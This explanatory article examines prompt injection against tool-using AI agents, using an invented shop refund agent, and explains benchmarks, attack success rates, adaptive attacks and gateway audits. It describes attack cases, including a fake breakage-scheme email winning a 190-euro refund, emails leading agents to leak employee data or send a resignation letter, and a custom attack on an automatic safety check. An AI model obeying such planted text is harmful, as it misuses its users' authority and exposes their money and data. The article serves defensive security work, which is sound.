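# Security of model-generated tool calls: why a deceived agent's permitted actions can still cause harm

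## How a tool call is made and the two ways to protect it

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that runs it in a loop and carries out the actions it proposes. The model produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." To send an email or pay a refund, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives a value for each of the tool's arguments. Ordinary software then carries out the request.

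Agents are useful largely because they can read material such as email, web pages and order records. Much of it comes from strangers, who can word a message so that the model proposes a call the user never asked for. The call does harm only when software executes it. A defender can therefore make the model harder to fool, or change the software around it to limit the damage a fooled model can do.

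### From a user's message to a refund

In a constructed example, an online shop's support staff use an agent to work through customer email. Two pieces of software, a harness and a gateway, sit between the model and its six tools. The harness assembles the model's input, receives the model's proposed calls and passes them on. The gateway allows or denies each call under a policy the shop wrote.

| Tool | What it does | What the gateway requires |
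|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | returns a message from the support inbox | no condition |
| `lookup_order` | returns an order's contents, price and delivery status | no condition |
| `update_customer` | changes a customer's record | no condition |
| `issue_refund` | pays money back to a customer | a customer on file, and at most 200 euros per refund |
| `send_email` | sends a message from the shop | a customer on file as recipient |
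| `write_report` | saves a report for the shop's managers | a file in one particular folder |

The user, a member of the support staff, asks the agent to answer the new email about order 4417 and to refund the customer if the complaint is fair. The harness sends the model the shop's standing instructions, the definitions of the six tools and the user's message in one request. The model replies with a call to `read_email`. The gateway allows the call, the mail software fetches the email, and the harness sends the model a new request containing everything so far plus the text of the email.

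The email comes from customer C-2081, whose 38-euro lamp arrived broken. The model next proposes `lookup_order(order="4417")`. After the order's record is added to its input, it proposes `issue_refund(customer="C-2081", amount=38)`. The gateway checks these values against the policy. The customer is on file and 38 is less than 200, so the payment software moves the money and the model receives a confirmation. It then proposes a `send_email` call with an apology. The loop ends when the model answers in plain text without proposing another call.

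Now suppose the customer adds a paragraph claiming that the shop's breakage scheme pays 190 euros, that a colleague has already approved the sum, and that the refund must go out before the reply. No such scheme exists. If the model treats the paragraph as true, it proposes `issue_refund(customer="C-2081", amount=190)`. The gateway makes the same two comparisons as before and allows the call, because the policy does not compare a refund with the price of the order. The shop loses 152 euros without any software malfunctioning. This is a permitted call, meaning a call that the policy in force allows, whether or not the user would want it.

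### Why an email can act as an instruction

The customer's paragraph is a prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that is meant to make it do something its user did not ask for. The name comes from *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), a blog post published a day after Riley Goodside posted some examples. Goodside had asked GPT-3, a language model, to translate a passage into French. The passage told the model to ignore its directions and output a joke instead, and the model did. Willison attributed this to developers building prompts by joining their own instructions and someone else's text into one string.

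Willison compared prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field, such as a username field, and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that nothing in the username can run as a command. Willison hoped for a language model that would separate instructions from data in the same way, but in April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

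In Goodside's examples, the user supplied the hostile text. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker can instead plant text where the application will probably retrieve it, without having any access to the application. They demonstrated such attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, among other systems, and called them indirect prompt injection. The shop's email is an example, as is nearly every threat to an agent that has tools.

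Today's interfaces label the parts of the input. Anthropic's puts a tool's result in a marked block inside a message with the user's role, while the one in OpenAI's *Function calling* adds the result to the list of inputs as an item with its own type. In both cases, the label and the email reach the model as parts of one sequence, and the model computes its next words from the whole sequence. Training can make a model give weight to the labels, but it cannot make them enforce a separation between commands and data as a database engine does.

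*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examines how role labels are represented inside the model. It uses probes, which estimate from the model's internal state which role the model assigns to each word. In one experiment, text written in the style of a user was wrapped in the tags that mark a tool's output. If the tags had determined the role, the probes would have put the share of "user" near zero. Instead, it stayed between 76 and 88 per cent, and the share of "tool" never exceeded 20 per cent. These percentages describe an internal reading, not the odds that a particular model will obey a particular email, but they help explain why a model can give a paragraph that sounds like a colleague the same weight as one a colleague wrote.

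### The confused deputy

Computer security called this situation the "confused deputy" problem decades before language models. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files in that directory. The billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had the licence and let it overwrite the billing records.

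Hardy notes that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone added the licence. The compiler "serves two masters", he writes. It used the user's authority to write the debugging file and the company's to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify which authority applied to each write. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have had no token for it to give the compiler.

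The shop's agent can pay refunds on the shop's authority, and it takes a customer's words as input. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection in these terms, as untrusted content that borrows the authority of the human user. It also points out that an inbox is both a resource the agent needs permission to read and a source of hostile text.

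Some of Hardy's remedy applies to tool calls. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the program already has. For example, if the order is known from an earlier step, the refund tool should take no order number, and code should supply it. OpenAI presents this as a reliability tip, but it also improves security, because an email cannot alter a value that the model does not write. It helps less with the refund amount, which may depend on what the customer reports.

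Complete mediation, a principle from the 1970s, requires software to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. For agents, Surapani and colleagues take this to mean checking each tool call at the moment of use, instead of giving the agent one broad credential at the start that it keeps. The shop's gateway does check every call, and it still allowed the 190-euro refund. Complete mediation guarantees that a check takes place, but whether it tests for the right thing depends on whoever wrote the policy. The principle also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Agents make this difficult because the refund request reaches the gateway in the agent's name whether the staff member or the customer's paragraph prompted it.

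### Resisting deception and constraining its consequences

Training a model to ignore planted instructions, marking outside text as data and filtering suspicious input all aim at resistance. They lower the chance that the model proposes a bad call. Gateways, spending caps and human approval aim at constraint, which limits what happens once the model has proposed one. For a single hostile message the two combine like this:

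*expected loss = chance of deception × chance that the call passes the checks, given deception × loss when it passes*

A defender who measures each factor in the formula separately and then multiplies them can badly underestimate the expected loss. In an invented example, the shop's test emails demand refunds of thousands of euros and deceive the model one time in a hundred. The gateway stops 95 per cent of the calls on a list of bad calls, and no permitted refund exceeds 200 euros. The estimated loss is 0.01 × 0.05 × 200, or ten cents per hostile email. But a real attacker who has worked out the limit asks for 190 euros with a believable story. If the story deceives the model one time in ten and every resulting call passes the gateway, the expected loss is 0.10 × 1 × 190, or 19 euros per email, which is 190 times the estimate.

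Multiplying the three figures is valid only if they all describe the same attacks, and the attacker chooses the attacks. Some evidence suggests that a modest request is more likely to deceive the agent as well as to pass the gateway. Using *AgentDojo*, a test suite for agents, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that injections rarely succeeded against that year's models when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code.

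Attackers can also learn from refusals. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) built a gateway and had another language model try to get around it for 40 rounds, giving that model the reason for each denial. The gateway denied all 29 unauthorised calls. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were harmless calls that it rightly allowed. This is a good result over a small number of attempts, but it only covers calls that the policy forbade. An attacker who is content with a permitted call doesn't need to get around the gateway, and if a call is denied because of the amount, he learns to ask for less.

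Constraint, unlike resistance, works the same way whatever caused the bad call. Mellafe Zuvic notes that someone might have tampered with the model itself, so that a trigger phrase produces a malicious call. The gateway would treat that call exactly as it treats one caused by a hostile email. Resistance still matters a good deal, because the shop's gateway does not stop false refunds below its ceiling of 200 euros. For those refunds, halving the chance of deception halves the loss if attacks stay the same.

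### The argument from customer-service staff

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) makes an unusually concrete case for constraint. It reports that early injections were blunt commands, to which models have become less vulnerable, and that the effective ones now resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use to manipulate people. One email from 2025, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI, posed as a follow-up on restructuring documents and assured the reader's assistant that it had full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the email worked half the time against ChatGPT when the user had asked for deep research on the day's emails.

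If attacks look like this, a filter that sorts incoming text into malicious and normal has to detect lies, often without the context that would expose them. OpenAI reports that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks. Businesses have long had a similar problem. A support worker who can give out refunds and gift cards hears from people who claim that a refund never arrived, or who make threats. The employer sets rules but still expects some callers to mislead the worker. So other systems, which callers can't persuade, cap the refunds a customer can receive and flag probable phishing emails. OpenAI therefore recommends asking what controls would apply to a human in the agent's position, and building those.

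The comparison with a human worker seems right about where limits belong, but it may lead to limits that are too loose. A worker whom one caller has fooled can grow suspicious of the next, and a colleague may not fall for the same story. A shop that runs a thousand sessions of one model has, in effect, a thousand workers with the same blind spot, and an attacker can send a paragraph that works once to many of them. A cap per refund that suits a person could therefore be far too high for the agent. OpenAI offers no figures for how well such limits perform. It expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but grants that such a model will not always be feasible or affordable.

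OpenAI uses source-and-sink analysis, an older technique from software security, to find where limits are needed. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink is an action that becomes dangerous under that influence. An attack needs both. In the shop, `read_email` is the obvious source, and `lookup_order` becomes another if the order record includes a delivery note that the customer typed. The sinks are `issue_refund`, `send_email`, `update_customer` and `write_report`. There would be hardly any sink if the agent could only read email and answer the staff member on screen, and no obvious source if it only issued refunds from a list drawn up by the accounts department.

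OpenAI gives an example of protecting a sink. Attackers mostly try to make ChatGPT send secret information from the conversation to an outsider. OpenAI says the model refuses in most of the cases the company knows of. For the rest, a mechanism named Safe Url detects when information from the conversation is about to be sent out. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission.

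### The view from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre

Three months earlier, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, had published a stronger version of the same conclusion. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, criticises the comparison with which Willison began. He thinks prompt injection will probably never have a fix like the one for SQL injection, though security professionals who know SQL injection tend to assume it will. A database engine treats commands and data differently, whereas in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". In his view, training and marking impose a distinction on a technology that does not contain one.

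He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Unlike the problem with Hardy's compiler, the model's confusion has no cure, so the shop can only reduce how often attacks succeed and how much harm they do. He estimates that harm by assuming the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. If the shop's agent has no gateway, the attacker could issue any refund of any size. With the gateway, the attacker could still issue any number of refunds of up to 200 euros each, to anyone on file, and do whatever the other five tools permit. This is still far from safe, but the shop can at least list what an attacker could do.

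David C and OpenAI agree that fixed rules outside the model should limit what it can do. But OpenAI expects models to eventually resist manipulation better than people do, while David C expects some risk to remain that no product will remove. He adds that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate this risk, a point that a company selling agents has less reason to emphasize.

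He passes on a strict rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. A customer cannot issue a refund, so an agent that has read a customer's email could not issue one either. This would protect the shop from the false 190-euro claim, but the agent could no longer do most of what the shop wanted it for.

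### Attack success rate, utility and AgentDojo

Measuring that trade-off requires both attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed, and utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes with a defence switched on. Neither means much alone. For example, an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks.

AgentDojo, a suite that Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, measures both. It simulates four environments: a bank, a travel agency, the chat service Slack, and an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each goal with each user task in the same environment gives 629 security cases.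 In every case, the suite plants the attack where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as in the body of an email. The agent then works on the user's task with tools that change the simulated data. At the end, ordinary code checks the resulting data to see, for example, whether the bill was paid and whether the attacker got the money. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

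The suite reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it solves the user's task without adversarial side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. One attacker goal in the travel environment is to book the most expensive hotel in Paris, while in one of the user tasks there, the user wants a cheap, well-rated hotel in London. A list of approved tools cannot block this attack without also blocking the user's task, because both need the booking tool.

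The 2024 AgentDojo scores are out of date, but the suite is still in use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 task pairs in it, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to compare 13 models from six providers.

Attack success rates from different studies often measure different things. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful when the agent has carried out the malicious action. Mellafe Zuvic counts it as successful once the model issues an unauthorised call, even though his test software stops the call from doing real damage. If the shop's model proposed a refund of 5,000 euros and the gateway denied it, he would record a success for the attacker and AgentDojo would record a failure. In the formula, the rate of proposed calls estimates the chance of deception, and the rate of executed calls, with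 the gateway in place, estimates that chance multiplied by the chance of passing the checks. Even the first estimate can make a model look more resistant than it is, because Debenedetti and colleagues found that weak models were often deceived by the injection but then bungled the attacker's task. Neither rate measures the size of the loss, since a false refund of 5 euros and one of 200 euros each count as one success.

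## Measuring how often the model is deceived

How often an attacker deceives a model depends on the model's training, how the harness presents outside text, and how much effort the attacker makes. Any published attack success rate comes from one combination of these, and the headline figure rarely describes that combination. Some rates that developers published in 2026 are close to zero and a few are exactly zero, so it matters what they count.

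### Training the model

Adversarial training means finding attacks that succeed against a model and then training the model to carry on with the user's task when it meets them. It is limited by the quality of the attacks found. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to attack its Atlas browser agent. Before committing to an attack, the attacking model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent against it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises the draft and tries again several times. Reinforcement learning that rewards successful attacks improves the attacking model further.

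One attack it found was an email that sat in a user's inbox until the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against its best automated attacks and shipped it to all Atlas users. The company hopes to find such attacks before outsiders do, because outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) presents a later attacking model trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other.

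This relies on real attacks resembling the ones that came up in training. A model may learn to resist a family of tricks and still fall for one that neither the attacking model nor the company's human testers tried.

Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's standing instructions outrank the user's, and instructions in text that arrives through a tool should have no authority. This ranking only works if the model can tell where text came from, and in the role-confusion experiments, a model's internal sense of the source followed the text's style more than its labels. The ranking also covers only instructions. The customer with the broken lamp can leave every command out of his email and just state that the breakage scheme pays 190 euros. The agent needs facts from customers' emails to do its job, and a rule against obeying those emails doesn't help it decide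 which claims to believe.

### Marking and filtering the input

A shop that buys its model from someone else can't retrain it, but it can change what the model reads. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to isolate untrusted input, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The shop's harness might put a particular symbol between the words of an incoming email and tell the model never to follow instructions in text with that symbol. The customer can't remove the symbols, because the harness adds them after the email arrives. But the model still reads the words, so the symbols help only as far as its training makes it ignore instructions in marked text.

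A detector is a separate classifier that reads incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Microsoft sells one, Prompt Shields. Detectors rely on hostile text looking different from ordinary text, and the restructuring email that fooled ChatGPT in half of OpenAI's tests looked ordinary. It included the theft of an employee's details in a short list of chores, some harmless, such as finalising job descriptions and checking budgets. The email was also on topic, because the test prompt had asked the agent to check every source that might be relevant to the user's process for new employees.

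To catch it, a classifier would have needed information showing that the meeting never took place or that the "compliance" system belonged to a stranger. The shop's filter has the same problem with the breakage scheme, because nothing in the paragraph is suspicious unless the reader knows that the shop has no such scheme. Making the filter stricter would not help much, since an honest complaint about a broken lamp is also an email from a stranger asking for money, and blocking such complaints would make the agent less useful to the shop.

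The user's wording matters too. OpenAI advises against broad requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for a planted request to pass as part of the task. The shop's staff member makes a safer request than the user in the ChatGPT test, because it names one order and one decision.

### Rates from the latest models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the company's flagship model in September, gives the most detailed recent figures. In one test, OpenAI used GPT-Red to hide instructions in third-party content. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of these attacks, averaged over queries, compared with 96.23 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so its failure rate was about 18 times lower. When the attacker was the user, trying to override the developer's instructions, Astra resisted 99.99 per cent.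 OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so the test may favour the model.

Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems against attacks, ran 1,810 selected attacks on agents that were writing code, calling tools or operating a computer. The attackers' aims included stealing data and making unauthorised payments. With its safeguards on, Astra had an estimated 8.5 per cent chance of failing at least once in 15 attack attempts on a scenario. The attacks date from early 2026, months before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to it.

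Anthropic uses a Gray Swan benchmark as well. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the company's results for Claude Opus 5, which was deceived 0.2 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports similar or better performance on all its injection tests, but Anthropic also describes the model as more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions.

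Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models from many developers, is newer still. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives its best and worst results for prompt injection, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a result for the Chinese company Moonshot. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) repeats a figure from OpenAI for GPT-6 Sol, a model in the same family as Astra.

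| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own, indirect attacks | 1 | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own, indirect attacks | 1 | 2.87% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, in OpenAI's card | up to 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | up to 15 | 2.0% | Schneier |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | up to 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
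| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan's tracker | not given | 64.7% | Fakti |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | up to 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

Figures in the fourth column are more reliably compared within one company's card than between cards. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark is 20.0 per cent in Anthropic's card and 27.0 per cent in OpenAI's, so the two companies' tests must differ in some way. The column therefore doesn't establish that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. The order of models can also change between tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average rates in OpenAI's own test of 3.77 per cent for Sol, 3.32 for Terra and 2.94 for Luna, which makes Sol the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models, but Sol is the strongest of them in the benchmark results that Schneier quotes.

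OpenAI also tested Sol and Astra on a simulated message board where posts urged any visiting agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions 52 per cent of the time and Astra never did. The 3.77 per cent figure isn't an estimate of what happens in ordinary use, and neither is the 52 per cent, because OpenAI had repeatedly revised the message board test to bring out bad behaviour.

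### Attack surface and safeguards

The environment in which an agent encounters hostile text can matter more than which model it runs. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without added safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface by viewing the screen and clicking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. In October, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) described results for Claude Haiku 5.5 in which graphical computer use was still the weak spot.

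The shop's agent reads text and calls six tools, so a score for tool use is more useful to the shop than one for browsing or coding. Some of the most striking scores also reflect protective software that the developer runs around the model. VentureBeat reports that in May 2026, attacks on a browser agent using Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* says that two months later Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, tested in the company's own software. A shop that puts the same model in its own harness has to find out which of those safeguards come with it.

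VentureBeat also distinguishes the rate per attempt, which is the share of all attempts that succeed, from the rate per scenario, which is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The rate per scenario is higher whenever attempts within a scenario have mixed results. If an attacker makes ten attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds once in each of three scenarios, the rate is 3 per cent per attempt and 30 per cent per scenario.

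### A comparison of 27 models

The figures so far mostly concern expensive models, but a shop that answers thousands of emails a day may well choose a cheap one. Mellafe Zuvic, whose gateway appeared in the previous section, also summarises a test of 27 models. In each trial, the model read planted text that presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. Fixed code, rather than a language model, then checked whether the model had issued the forbidden call or revealed a planted secret. The mean attack success rate was 0.603 for the 12 low-cost models, about 3.2 times the rate of 0.189 for the 15 flagships.

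Individual models varied widely around these averages. Among the low-cost models, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted the unauthorised action every time. The flagship Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did, though Mellafe Zuvic notes that both groups contain models with high rates. He gives no confidence interval for the two means, so the factor of 3.2 is a rough indication. He sorted the models by price and suitability for heavy traffic, without knowing which ones companies use. The rates measure attempted calls, not successful thefts.

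In a separate set of paired trials, Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude demand for an action with wording that made the same action seem part of the task. Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7 per cent of trials after the crude demand and in 45.9 per cent after the plausible wording. Gemma 3 12B's rate rose from zero to 57.1 per cent, so testing it only with crude demands would have missed this vulnerability. Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, showed the opposite effect in Spanish, where the plausible wording lowered its rate from 24 to 4 per cent. In English its rate rose from 32 to 52 per cent. Mellafe Zuvic suspects that the unusual way he had to run this model may have played a part.

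For the paired trials, he acknowledges that one author wrote all the material, that the planted text always arrived by the same route, and that each scenario lasted a single turn. A real customer can write back after a refusal. The sweep is by the same single author, and its results are not a ranking of the models now on sale. Haiku 5.5 is a cheap model, yet Help Net Security reports that it largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than Anthropic's larger models on Gray Swan's benchmark. A low price is a reason to test a model carefully, but it doesn't determine how well the model resists attacks.

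### The arithmetic of persistence

Sending another email costs the attacker almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and

*chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

PYMNTS reports that Anthropic measured a 1 per cent attack success rate against an adaptive attacker combining several known techniques. At 1 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent after 10 attempts, passes 50 per cent at the 69th, and reaches 63 per cent after 100. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2 per cent, the chance would be about 18 per cent after 100 attempts and 86 per cent after 1,000.

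Real attempts are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the formula would give 38 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for a hundred. The measured rates are lower probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose 5 scenarios in 100 have a weakness that works every time and the other 95 have none. One attempt per scenario then succeeds in 5 per cent of them, and so do a hundred attempts. Whenever the chance of success varies between scenarios in this way, the formula overstates how often repeated attempts succeed. It also did so for Opus 4.6 on its graphical interface, where independence would make success within 200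 attempts practically certain but the measured rate was 78.6 per cent.

A low measured rate does not protect the shop from an attacker who can reuse a successful story. Suppose one story in a hundred deceives the shop's model, and that this story works every time. An attacker who sends a hundred different stories gets one refund, and the shop measures a rate of 1 per cent. That rate applies only to his first hundred emails. Afterwards he sends only the story that worked, and every email gets him a refund.

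Attempts also stop being independent when the attacker learns from each refusal. The customer who asks for 190 euros may get a reply explaining that the shop refunds the purchase price and needs a photograph. In his next email, he claims a higher purchase price and attaches a photograph. His tenth attempt may therefore be much more likely to succeed than his first, in which case the formula understates the danger.

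### Attackers who adapt

Testing with a fixed set of attacks doesn't account for attackers learning how a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the specific defence. A low success rate for attacks that predate a defence is therefore weak evidence that it will stop attackers who have had time to study it.

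A more recent case is Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. According to *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026), an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each and reported a success rate of 0.00 per cent. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then built an attack specifically for Auto Mode that succeeded roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time, on a small sample. His attack led the model to run his code in response to an ordinary request to summarise a web page, without giving it any harmful instruction.

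Zero successful attacks in 720 runs puts an upper bound on the true success rate. If the runs had been independent samples of the attacks that Auto Mode will face, a true rate above about 0.4 per cent would have produced at least one success with 95 per cent probability. But the ten runs of each scenario are much alike, so it is safer to count 72 samples, which raises the bound to about 4 per cent. The same reasoning gives a bound of about 2.3 per cent for Opus 5, which had no successful attacks against it in 129 browser scenarios. All of these bounds assume that future attacks will resemble the test attacks, which Rehberger's did not.

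Developers have responded by using adaptive attackers in their own tests, as Anthropic did for Haiku 5.5, and in training, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. Testing with adaptive attackers gives better evidence than a score on a fixed list of attacks. The measured rate still depends on how inventive the simulated attacker is and how long it may keep trying, so it is hard to interpret if the model's card omits either.

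### How many attacks arrive

Every rate above assumes that an attack has reached the model. To turn a rate into a yearly loss, the shop also needs to know how many hostile emails it receives, which laboratory tests can't measure. Famous cases don't supply that number either, because they show that an attack is possible but not how often criminals attempt it. Outside researchers reported the restructuring email to OpenAI, and OpenAI's own attacking model wrote the resignation email. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an injection could extract data without the user doing anything.

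The shop can get some idea of how often its agent is deceived from its own records. Reading a random sample of old emails would turn up clumsy injections, but skilful ones look like honest complaints. Comparing each past refund with the price of the order would reveal more, because it finds overpayments whatever the email said. An agent deployed last week has no such history, and a first month without incidents may only mean that no attacker has noticed it yet.

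### Whether resistance can be a boundary

The recent trend favors relying on the model's resistance to deception. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), was more excited about Opus 5 being "very hard to prompt inject successfully" than about any of its capability scores. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person, and there is some logic to this. A model that understands the shop's business should notice that a lamp costing 38 euros does not justify a refund of 190. But intelligence alone evidently doesn't make a model resistant, since Sol did worse than the less capable Terra and Luna in OpenAI's own test.

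In its account of Atlas, OpenAI calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. It concedes that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees difficult, and says it aims to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive.

Mellafe Zuvic argues that the model should never decide whether a call is authorised, however well it scores. He treats it as an untrusted reader of text that an attacker may have written. For example, his puzzling result for Latam-GPT may mean that the model is more robust in Spanish, or the way he ran it may have distorted the figures, but he would put the same check behind it either way. A boundary is useful because the defender knows in advance which calls it excludes. If attacks on the model succeed 0.2 per cent of the time, the defender can't rule out any particular call, and a patient attacker can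 look for the attacks that work.

That argument seems right where a single success would be ruinous, for instance if one email could make the agent send out the whole customer file. It is weaker for small losses, since the shop already accepts that its human staff will sometimes pay a false claim and can absorb the loss. At 0.2 per cent, a false claim for 190 euros costs the shop an average of 38 cents per hostile email, if the rate holds for the stories this attacker tells. At the 60.3 per cent that Mellafe Zuvic measured for cheap models, the average would be about 115 euros, and the gateway allows the refund in both cases.

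## Listing the permitted calls that can do harm

The owner of a gateway can read in its policy which calls it blocks, but finding the harmful calls it allows takes more work because nobody writes a rule for them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it may take there. The shop's gateway also checks individual calls, and it still allows the false 190-euro refund. An audit can find other calls like that one before an attacker does.

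### Auditing each tool

For each tool, the auditor records what the policy allows, who can influence the arguments, and the worst result an allowed call could have.

The list of permitted calls should come from the gateway's configuration, because the managers may think the policy allows less than it does. For example, the policy sets no condition on `update_customer`, so the agent can change any field of any customer's record, including the email address and the bank account that receives refunds. The managers may think of this tool as a way to correct a misspelt street.

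To find out who can influence a call, the auditor checks where each argument's value could come from. In a refund, the customer number might come from the staff member, while the amount depends on what the customer says happened. The customer can therefore raise the amount by exaggerating the damage, even without naming a sum.

To find the worst result, the auditor assumes, as David C does, that the attacker can make the model propose any call. This compromised-model assumption is pessimistic, but it avoids arguments about whether a particular trick would work, and the answer stays valid when the shop changes models.

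| Tool | What the policy allows | Who can influence the arguments | Worst result of one allowed call |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | any message in the inbox | the user, or a sender who refers to another message | hostile text or someone's private message enters the model's input |
| `lookup_order` | any order | the user, or anyone who quotes an order number | a stranger's address and purchases enter the model's input |
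| `update_customer` | any change to any record | the user, or anyone who reports a change of details | an attacker's bank account replaces a customer's |
| `issue_refund` | up to 200 euros to a customer on file | the user, or anyone who describes a problem | the shop loses 200 euros |
| `send_email` | any text to a customer on file | anyone whose text the agent has read | a customer receives another customer's data, or a fraud in the shop's name |
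| `write_report` | any text in one folder | anyone whose text the agent has read | managers act on a false statement |

Some harm takes several calls. Six tools allow 55,980 different sequences of two to six calls, even before anyone varies the arguments, so the auditor can't go through them one at a time. It is quicker to list, for each piece of data that a tool can write, the calls and gateway checks that rely on it. In the shop, this list shows that the gateway restricts `send_email` to customers' addresses on file, but `update_customer` can change those addresses. An attacker who gets the agent to make both calls can send email to any address.

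The auditor should also ask how often the agent could repeat each call before anyone noticed, since the policy doesn't limit the number of refunds.

Surapani and colleagues would ask further questions about every call, including whose authority it uses and for what task. The shop's gateway can't determine either, because it receives only the tool's name and the argument values.

### Two quick screens

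A full audit takes time, but two simpler tests need only a description of the agent. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into finding private data and sending it to the attacker. Willison advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination entirely.

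The shop's agent has all three. It reads strangers' emails, looks up orders and sends email. Limiting `send_email` to customers on file makes it harder for data to reach an attacker but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker can get on file by buying something.

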